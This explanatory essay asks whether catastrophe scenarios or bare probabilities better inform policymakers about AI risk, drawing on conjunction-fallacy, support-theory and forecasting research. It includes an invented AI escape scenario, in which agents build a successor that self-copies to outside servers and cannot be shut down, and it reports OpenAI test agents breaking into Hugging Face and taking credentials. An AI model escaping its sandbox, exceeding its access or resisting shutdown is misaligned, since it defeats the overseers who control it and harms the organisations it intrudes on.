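# Do concrete scenarios or bare probabilities move policymakers on AI risk?

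## Scenarios, probabilities and how to judge their effect on policymakers

People who believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have spent years trying to persuade governments to prepare for one. Some write stories about how it could unfold, some state a percentage, and some point to something an AI system has already done. Since the early 1980s, psychologists, political scientists and forecasting researchers have compared these approaches, mostly on subjects other than AI. Their results bear on which approaches move policymakers, meaning elected officials, senior civil servants, military officers and the staff who advise them. They also bear on the harder question of whether the policymakers who are moved end up with sounder judgment than before.

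### One risk in three forms

An adviser could use a scenario to present to a minister the risk that people lose control of an AI system that can improve itself. A scenario is a concrete account of a chain of future events, with actors, steps and often dates. In a short invented example, a company hands most of its research in 2029 to its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Within months the agents build a successor that the company's staff do not understand. The successor copies itself to outside servers, and by the time the company tells the government, nobody can switch it off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, describes the mechanism behind such scenarios: AI systems that automate AI research could compress years of progress into months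 or weeks, inside a laboratory, before outsiders notice.

The minister learns from the scenario how the harm might come about and where a government might step in, but not how likely any of it is. The government might, for instance, require a company to report before it hands over its research. Each step the writer adds can only lower the probability of the whole chain, though the detail may make the story easier to believe. The extreme case is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

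The adviser could instead give a bare probability, the chance of an outcome without an explanation of how it would happen. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported one from Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but judged the risk from existing models to be low. The headline included the 10% but omitted "more than" and his view of existing models.

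A minister who hears only a probability can judge how much priority the risk might deserve, but not what to do about it or why to accept the figure. Even the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, grant that the risk would be a top priority if it really were 10% over a few decades. But Sarma and colleagues point out that a decisionmaker who hears of a 20% chance still knows little about whether a given course of action would change it. On whether to accept the figure, Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Any sensible listener would ask for the evidence, and a minister who acts on a forecast has to pass that evidence on to the people who bear the burden of the policy.

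An incident here means something harmful or alarming that an AI system has done outside a test. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them in what it took to be an isolated environment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know at the time that they were attacking another company. A minister can conclude that such an attack is possible and that a leading developer missed this one. The incident does not show how often this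 will happen again, or how AI could go from stealing credentials to causing human extinction. Explaining the latter requires an argument, which will usually be a scenario.

A demonstration is a staged showing or measured test of what an AI system can do, such as a briefing at which officials watch a model break into a practice network. Unlike an incident, it has an organiser who chooses the conditions, so officials see what the system can do under those conditions and not how it behaves in ordinary use.

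Any of these forms can be more or less vivid. Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture information is, and it does not reliably indicate how strong the information is as evidence. A film of one staged attack is more vivid than a table of ten thousand test results, but it is probably weaker evidence.

Planners often combine scenarios and probabilities. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) describes central-bank staff who give policymakers a baseline forecast together with six or seven alternative scenarios, good and bad. For AI, *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that insurance analysts then estimate the probability and losses of each, and that the two groups go back and forth. An experiment that compares a scenario with a bare probability therefore tests two extremes, though an adviser could present both together.

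### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose an adviser gives each of ten unrelated forecasts a 70% chance. If the adviser is well calibrated, about seven will come true. If only four do, the adviser was probably overconfident.

Ten forecasts are a small sample. If an adviser correctly gives each of ten events a 70% chance, exactly seven will happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer will happen about 15% of the time. A single forecast is almost no evidence of an adviser's accuracy, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Evaluators therefore collect many forecasts near the same probability and check what share came true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) sets out this method.

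Forecasting skill also requires more than calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

### Attention, belief, support and action

When researchers or campaigners report that a warning "worked", they may mean any of four outcomes. Attention means an official notices the subject and spends time on it. Belief is what the official thinks is true, including how probable a harm is. Support is a stated preference for a policy. Action is the use of official power, such as a vote, a budget, a binding rule or an order to an agency.

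The US Senate's response to the Hugging Face attack illustrates how attention and broad support can exist without legislation. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that on September 10, 2026, the Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to safety information. Both senators were paying attention and making some small use of their office. Support was also broad, with lawmakers in both parties agreeing that technology companies needed more guardrails. Yet even narrow bills had failed over the years, and Congress had done little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards.

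Officials can also believe a forecast without supporting action on it. Two officials may accept the same forecast and choose differently because they weigh security against innovation differently, or because one has no money to spend. Preparation does not require a high probability either. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Officials who believe a forecast and want to act on it may still lack anything specific to do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that existing AI scenarios have been neglected because nobody has turned them into statements of what a government must be able to do.

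The outcomes also differ in how long they last. A durable judgment is a belief or policy position that a person still holds after time has passed, counterarguments have been heard and the news has faded. A questionnaire that officials fill in straight after a briefing cannot show whether their judgments are durable.

### Alarm and dismissal

The value of a rise in concern depends on where the official started and what the evidence supports, though campaigners count a rise as a success. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of some disaster. One minister begins at 1% and another at 40%, and a briefing raises both by ten points. The first minister is now nearly right at 11%, while the second is even further off at 50%. A study that reported only the average would show a ten-point rise in concern, but not that the briefing had made one minister's estimate less accurate.

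Here, alarm means a belief or response stronger than the evidence supports, and dismissal means one that is weaker. Both are harmful errors. An alarmed government may ban a useful technology, or spend money on an unlikely danger that it needed for a more likely one, and a dismissive government may have no plan when harm occurs. An official can make both errors at once, for example by overestimating the chance of extinction this year while ignoring a documented weakness in the country's hospitals.

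### Judging beliefs about an event that has never happened

A researcher cannot judge whether an official is too alarmed or too dismissive about an AI catastrophe without some idea of the right probability, and no track record supplies one. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes explicit that calibration is a property of sets of predictions. Human extinction can happen at most once, and no one would survive to score the forecasts. Forecasters instead offer a subjective probability, which *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains as a statement about an assessor's beliefs given the available knowledge. Risk analysts often compare such probabilities with coins and dice. For instance, someone who gives an event an 11% chance should be as confident that it will happen as that two dice will total five.

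Such beliefs vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who relay these figures, argue that past performance cannot show which group to trust. They imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so badly overstates every very rare risk. If the two forecast different events, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one would have the better Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what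 happened. If they forecast the same events, tens of thousands might be enough, but nobody has a list that long for catastrophes, so the objection still holds for very small probabilities. It has less force against a claim of 10%, where the dispute is over whether skill on ordinary questions applies to catastrophes at all.

Researchers can still test an official's beliefs indirectly, for example by checking that the probabilities are coherent, or consistent with one another. The chance of extinction from AI by 2040 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and neither can exceed the chance of extinction from all causes. The answer should also stay roughly the same when only the wording of the question changes. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from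 AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how researchers asked. Those who first saw example odds of other rare events gave far lower figures. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, but a presentation that leaves officials with incoherent ones has not informed them.

A second test is accuracy on short-term questions. An official who claims to understand where AI is heading should predict better than chance what models will be able to do next spring. Hickman, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends probabilities partly because they let others track who has been right about AI progress. But Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on next year's test scores and poorly calibrated on vague questions about later decades. Poor short-term accuracy is therefore a better reason to distrust someone than good short-term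 accuracy is to trust them.

The tournament's organisers tried a different stand-in and asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This might mean that people who understand the opposing arguments worry less, but it might equally mean that people with ordinary opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

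The most useful test for comparing presentations is whether officials respond to strong evidence and not to weak evidence. Evidence is strong when it is much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested how ordinary people respond to each. They gave 500 participants even odds on two possibilities, then a single clue, and varied the strength of the clue across 16 levels. Participants overreacted to weak clues and underreacted to strong ones. On the fitted curve, a clue that should raise a person's estimate from 50% to 51% raises it to about 52%, and one that should raise it to 90% raises it only to about 83%. Participants also gave too little weight to the number of clues.

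The same economists found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options, where people had real money at stake. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. Most news about AI catastrophe is weak evidence about a distant outcome, so this research suggests that people will overreact to it, whether it is reassuring or frightening. An experimenter could check for this by giving some officials an unsigned anecdote and others an independently repeated test, both in the same format and equally well written. If both groups changed their views by the same amount, they would be responding to the format rather than the evidence.

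### Why results from the public may not hold for officials

Nearly all participants in such experiments are members of the public, who can change their minds privately and without consequences. Legislators have a party with its own position, constituents who may punish a change of mind, and lobbyists who will quickly present the opposing case. Legislators can therefore respond differently from the public to the same text, and their private beliefs may not decide how they vote.

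Officials also seldom see a message in its original form. Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson (2020), in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, use a model with four parts: the source, the message, the audience and the channel. Print and personal contact were the most common channels, and the studies they reviewed gave more support to starting early, good timing and trusted go-betweens than to the message alone. They add that corporations and trade associations often have disproportionate influence in the United States. A busy legislator may see only an aide's summary, and cutting a forty-page scenario to two lines removes most of its concrete detail.

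There is little direct evidence on this. Ashcraft and colleagues screened 5,225 titles and abstracts published over four decades and found 27 studies that systematically examined how research reached US policymakers. Only six relied on quantitative methods, and all 27 concerned social policy, such as health, education and child welfare.

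## The 1982 forecasters' experiment

Some of the earliest evidence comes from professional forecasters, whose work resembles that of the staff who advise officials. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. Their 1983 paper, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported that these forecasters considered a two-event scenario more probable than one of its events alone.

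### A diplomatic break, with and without an invasion

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. An invasion was easy to picture, since Poland's government had imposed martial law only seven months earlier. No forecaster saw both questions, and all of them answered on the same nine-point scale, from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

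The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. A difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying all n answers together and taking the nth root. This keeps one answer of 25% from outweighing dozens of answers below 1%.

The two averages cannot both be right. Call the break A and the invasion B. Every possible 1983 that contains both events also contains the break, so

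P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

If the chance of both events really was 0.47%, then the chance of a break was 0.47% plus the chance of a break without an invasion, such as one over a clash in the Middle East.

The scenario more than tripled the estimate, but only from 0.14% to 0.47%, and both groups considered the outcome very unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman also asked the forecasters only how likely the outcome was, not what a government should do about it, and a minister might well treat the two estimates the same way.

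Other questions produced the same pattern. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman had asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia about disasters in the following year. Students asked about a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people put its chance at 2.2%. Those asked about a California earthquake that caused such a flood put it at 3.1%, although the first description also covers floods with other causes and in other places. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this effect was smaller because a large fall in consumption brings prices to mind without a prompt.

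### Why a cause makes an outcome seem more likely

To estimate the chance of a break in relations, a forecaster has to think of the many ways one could happen. When the question mentions a Soviet invasion of Poland, it is much easier to judge whether an invasion would lead to a break, and it quite possibly would. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people use this high conditional probability, the chance of a break given an invasion, as an anchor and adjust too little from it. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%, but people think of the 30%.

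Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the causal link mattered by removing it. They told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement was chosen by 58%. Other students compared a heart attack for Mr. F. with a heart attack for Mr. F. and an age over 55 for an unrelated Mr. G. Only 29% of them chose the longer statement. Heart attacks and ages over 55 were as common as before, but Mr. G.'s age didn't help to explain Mr. F.'s heart attack.

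Adding a motive can similarly make an event seem more likely. Students ranked what the police might conclude about a businessman with a smuggling conviction, by how likely each conclusion was. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it added that the killing was "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The motive rules out a killing for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. It also makes the killing easier to understand, and students seem to have judged that instead.

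Medical expertise did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising internists descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In 91% of direct comparisons, the internists ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom above the unusual symptom alone. These problems relied on resemblance to a typical patient rather than a causal story, so they are only partly comparable to the Poland question. When the researchers showed 24 other physicians their own errors, most looked surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. An official might therefore correct this mistake quickly once somebody points it out, but in a real briefing there may be nobody to do so.

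### Objections about wording, frequencies and new information

Most of the dispute has centred on a different problem from the same paper, which describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who has campaigned for anti-discrimination and anti-nuclear causes. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some of them may have read the shorter option as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case they made no error. Tversky and Kahneman therefore rewrote it as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the longer option higher. When another group bet on one of the options for a chance to win $10, 56% picked the longer one.

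In 1999 the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected more broadly that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean plausible or believable, and that a detailed account can sensibly be more plausible than a bare one. Tversky and Kahneman already had some evidence against this from a game in which the word "probability" never appeared. Students picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra colour at the front, so it was bound to come up less often. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence because it looked more typical of the die.

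The wording objection is even weaker against the Istanbul result. The forecasters chose percentages, and those who judged the break alone never saw the invasion scenario, so they had no reason to read the question as "a break without an invasion".

Gigerenzer (1991) raised a separate objection, that it is questionable to hold people to the laws of probability over a one-off event. He also argued that many of the supposed errors in Tversky and Kahneman's research programme shrink or vanish when people judge how many cases out of a group fit a description. Tversky and Kahneman's own 1983 paper contains some of the best evidence on counting. When students estimated the percentage of surveyed men who had had heart attacks, and the percentage who had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave the second figure a higher value. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description,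 only 25% did. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

Hertwig and Kahneman later tested the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In their 2001 study, counting alone did not eliminate the error, whichever phrase they used to join the two descriptions. The error disappeared only when they used phrases that Hertwig had proposed as less ambiguous and also removed the unrelated items from the list. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about how to interpret the result. An adviser warning about AI can use the remedy only as a thought experiment, by asking a minister to imagine 100 Earths, and the minister has no real count to check the answer against.

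The most important objection for scenarios is that, although the two averages conflict, the lower one may have been wrong. The forecasters who judged the break alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, the scenario gave the other group useful information, and 0.47% might have been the better estimate. The smaller effect for oil prices fits this explanation, because the forecasters didn't need a scenario to think of prices. But it also fits the explanation that an extra cause inflates the estimate. The conjunction rule shows only that at least one average was wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which average was better, because the probabilities were so low.

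Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to relying mainly on scenarios to estimate probabilities. On their evidence, an official who thinks an AI scenario is likely after hearing it has reason to check that judgment, though the scenario may have alerted the official to a possibility they hadn't considered.

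### Support theory and the effect of unpacking

Tversky returned to the problem a decade later with Derek Koehler. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis is its share of the total:

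judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative. If A is a broad category, unpacking it into a list of specific cases usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of cases they had overlooked or makes those cases more prominent.

Suppose a minister's support is 2 for "an AI catastrophe this century" and 18 for "no AI catastrophe", so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2/20, or 10%. Without offering new data, an adviser then replaces the catastrophe with three specific kinds: an AI system that escapes control, a terrorist who uses one to build a weapon, and an accident in a power grid. If each has a support of 1.5, the total rises to 4.5 and the probability to 4.5/22.5, or 20%. A rival adviser, also without new data, could instead list ways things might go well: progress could stall,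 regulators could act in time, or researchers could solve the technical problems. If that doubled the support for "no AI catastrophe" to 36, the original 10% would fall to about 5%.

Experiments confirmed the main predictions. In one, 196 Stanford students wrote down the last digit of their telephone number and estimated what percentage of married American couples had exactly that many children. Each digit is a separate family size, so the correct percentages cannot add up to more than 100%, but the average estimates for the ten digits added up to 199%. Each student thought about only one family size and so gave the others too little weight.

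In this pattern, which Tversky and Koehler call subadditivity, the judged probability of the whole is lower than the sum of the judged probabilities of its parts. They found it weaker when people judged frequencies, which matches the results on counting. Subadditivity alone doesn't show whether the estimate for the whole is too low or the estimates for the parts are too high, but when the parts add up to 199%, at least some of their estimates must be too high.

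### Imagining an outcome

A list or a story may raise an estimate because it gets people to picture the outcome. Carroll (1978) tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win considered him more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford win did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ from the other group's. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined outcome gave about the same answers as students who only imagined it. This counts against an explanation based on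 causes alone, since picturing the outcome was enough.

Later studies found the effect in people's judgments about their own lives and, in one case, in their behavior. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe an earlier study in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance. They attribute such effects to people's tendency to treat outcomes they can easily picture as likely. Their own study suggests that trying to imagine an illness can make it seem less likely if people struggle to picture it. A scenario about AI could therefore backfire if an official cannot picture it, for instance because it depends on unfamiliar technical steps.

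Repetition may add to the effect. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students imagine dozens of encounters with people they knew. The students imagined some encounters once, on the final day, and others four times, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Although nothing had happened to make the encounters more likely, repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant encounters and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. For neutral encounters, the rise from 2.66 to 2.79 could have been chance. The students rated emotional encounters as less plausible than neutral ones after imagining them once, but about equally plausible after imagining them four times.

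Two larger experiments on public dangers found no such effect. Bø and Wolff (2019), in *A Terrible Future*, randomly assigned 277 participants in Norway to four groups. One group vividly imagined sitting in a restaurant abroad and hearing explosions and gunfire. The other groups imagined that this could have happened on a past trip, thought in general terms about future attacks, or did no exercise. All four groups gave similar ratings for the risk of six kinds of terrorist attack. Terrorism may already be so vivid that a few minutes of imagination add nothing, so Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, tested floods and extreme temperatures. They again found no effect on perceived risk, whether the event was easy or hard to imagine.

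These results deserve weight because Bø and Wolff published their plans before collecting the data. But the results don't rule out a small effect, since the terrorism study was large enough to detect only a moderate one. Bø and Wolff also measured perceived risk, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be, while Carroll asked what people expected to happen. In the climate study's survey of tourists in Bergen, people who found the consequences of a climate event easier to imagine also tended to consider it more probable, but this could be because people find it easier to picture what they already expect. For AI, the safest reading is that imagining an event can raise a person's estimate of its probability but often doesn't, especially when the person already has a settled view of the danger.

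### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Political experts' forecasts are closer to policy than students' guesses about elections and holidays. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario exercises with such experts and described them in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants had long sold these exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, reasoning that clients who imagine more futures should become less sure of the one they expect. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had experts work through many scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy.

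Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts found each scenario more believable as they thought about it, and they did not lower their probabilities for the others to compensate. They also raised their estimates for outcomes that did not happen. Canada's survival is a single result, so it is weak evidence of what the right probability of a break-up was, but a total of 158% is an error regardless of what happened.

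The exercise had the largest effect on "foxes" who specialised in the subject. Tetlock uses "foxes" for experts who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, and "hedgehogs" for those who interpret events through one big theory. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but hedgehogs dismissed the strange scenarios and so kept their totals closer to 100%. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) reports a related difference in judgments about the past. Experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. A set of AI scenarios might therefore inflate the estimates of the most open-minded officials and leave the dogmatic ones unmoved, regardless of how good the scenarios were.

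Dividing each estimate by the total partly corrects the problem. An expert who gives one outcome 30% when the total is 158% would lower it to about 19%. The estimates then add up to 100%, but the method assumes that the exercise inflated every estimate in the same proportion, which is unlikely if some stories were better told than others. Tetlock and other researchers later tried to prevent the inflation in a large forecasting tournament. Their scenario training taught participants to imagine more futures and use decision trees, while warning them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%.

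### One long AI story and ten short ones

These findings support two opposite complaints about how people discuss AI. Sceptics say a detailed catastrophe story is too specific to be likely. People worried about AI reply that a catastrophe could happen in many ways. The example below uses invented numbers to show how both can be right. Its story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance if all the earlier steps have happened.

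| Step in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company hands most of its research to AI agents | 80% | 80% |
| The agents build a successor that the staff do not understand | 80% | 64% |
| The successor pursues a goal that nobody intended | 80% | 51% |
| It copies itself to outside servers | 80% | 41% |
| Nobody can shut it down | 80% | 33% |

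If a story has five steps and each seems 80% likely given the ones before it, a reader may finish about 80% sure of the whole story. Its probability is actually 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%. Each added detail, such as a date or the name of the company, lowers it further. A narrative as detailed as *AI 2027*, a 2025 account of how AI could escape human control, is therefore almost certain to be wrong in some details, as its writers presumably expect.

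Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, has made this point to people who share that fear. His essay "Conjunction Fallacy" retells the Istanbul experiment. Another, "Burdensome Details", argues that readers and writers of forecasts should notice every "and" and require separate evidence for each added detail.

But the 33% applies only to this story, not to AI catastrophe in general. Suppose an analyst writes ten other stories, each with a 2% chance of coming true, and defines them so that no two can both happen. The chance that one of them happens is 10 × 2%, or 20%. An official could correctly dismiss each story as 98% likely to be false and still be badly wrong to dismiss all ten. Tversky and Kahneman also warned in 1983 that people who think in scenarios favour an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps over an equally probable one that can happen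 in many unlikely ways.

Yudkowsky has also named an error on the sceptics' side, the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is to list many stages that an outcome supposedly requires, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a tiny result. A favourite example is Nate Silver's 2015 list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A single surprise is weak evidence that 2% was wrong, but the method has identifiable faults. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be higher than it looked at the start.

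This fault could greatly distort the estimate for the AI story. Someone asked today whether an AI system will copy itself to outside servers might say 30%. But the table needs the chance given that the system already pursues an unintended goal and its developers do not understand it, which could easily be 80%. If an analyst mistakenly used 30% for each of the last three steps, the result would fall from 33% to under 2%. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and that they often list stages the outcome doesn't need. In this story, the AI system may not need to copy itself if the company keeps running it because it is profitable.

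Multiplying the probabilities still gives the right answer if the steps really are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right. For the "many routes" reply to work, its ten stories must exclude one another, or the sum will count some futures twice, and each 2% must be a realistic estimate. If the analyst had inflated the estimates as much as Tetlock's experts did for Canada, correcting them would reduce the 20% to about 13%. The stories may also share an assumption, for example that AI will soon be able to do most AI research. Someone who gives that assumption only a 15% chance can't consistently give 20% to a set of stories that all depend on it.

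An adviser can guard against both errors by asking for several numbers. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that combines scenario planning with numerical forecasts of possible events. To apply this to AI, the adviser could ask a minister for the probability of any AI catastrophe before telling a story about one. Afterwards, the adviser could ask for the probabilities of that particular story, of catastrophe by some other route, and of no catastrophe, which should add up to 100%. If the minister gives the story a higher probability than they first gave to all catastrophes together, they have to decide whether the first figure left something out or the story seemed likely only because it was well told.

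## Words and numbers in experiments with national security officials

Government advisers often describe chances in words rather than numbers. The best-known misunderstanding this has caused came before the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) sent a force of Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. President John F. Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, to evaluate the plan. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds, and afterwards resented that his advisers had not expressed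 their doubts more clearly.

The phrase was probably not decisive by itself. In their memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were also favourable about the chance of initial military success. They warned that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, so a careful reader could find their doubts without knowing what "fair" meant. They were evaluating a landing near the city of Trinidad, which the planners later moved to the Bay of Pigs. A CIA article on the agency's own inquiry cites the historian Piero Gleijeses, who argued that the White House and the CIA held incompatible ideas of the likely outcome. The White House believed, for example, that a defeated force could escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas. Gray's explanation and the 30% figure come from a book published 18 years after the invasion.

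### Sherman Kent's table of odds

Sherman Kent had met the same problem a decade earlier at the CIA office that wrote intelligence estimates for the government. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes how, in March 1951, he and his colleagues called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". The head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the planner, who had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the phrase, and found that the odds they had in mind ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

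Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that tied five phrases to percentages. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about six points, "probable" meant 75%, and "chances about even" meant 50%. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take ten points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take five. These ranges left no phrase for a 15% chance. Kent and Foster reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

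Many of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted that they were right about the readers. Wark's survey for the CIA, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

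### Official word scales and their readers

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists later adopted scales like Kent's. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared several of these scales with what people understood by the words. The table gives three official scales as they stood in 2015, including one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The last column gives the ranges that best fitted the answers of more than 300 Americans.

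| Phrase | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% (for "highly unlikely") | below 10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | above 90% | 75–100% |

The American and British agencies share intelligence, but they gave every phrase a different range. Showing readers a scale did not solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues analysed answers from British and Australian readers who had seen sentences from an IPCC report alongside the IPCC's scale. Only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges. Ranges based on American readers' answers captured 50% and 45% of the same estimates, partly because they are wider at the extremes. For example, "very likely"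 covers any answer from 75% up on the readers' scale, but only answers above 90% on the IPCC's.

Professional analysts also departed from their own agencies' definitions. Among 27 British intelligence analysts, 56% of judgments matched the British scale, and 79% matched a scale that Ho and colleagues had built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an agency can reduce misunderstanding by asking people what they mean by a word before defining it. Ho and colleagues also recommend giving a number or a range alongside the word.

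### What rounding to words loses

A scale discards some information even if every reader follows it. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts came from the tournament where Tetlock's team tested its scenario training. Friedman and colleagues rounded each forecast to the middle of a category, as though the forecaster had used only a word. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding (lower scores are better).

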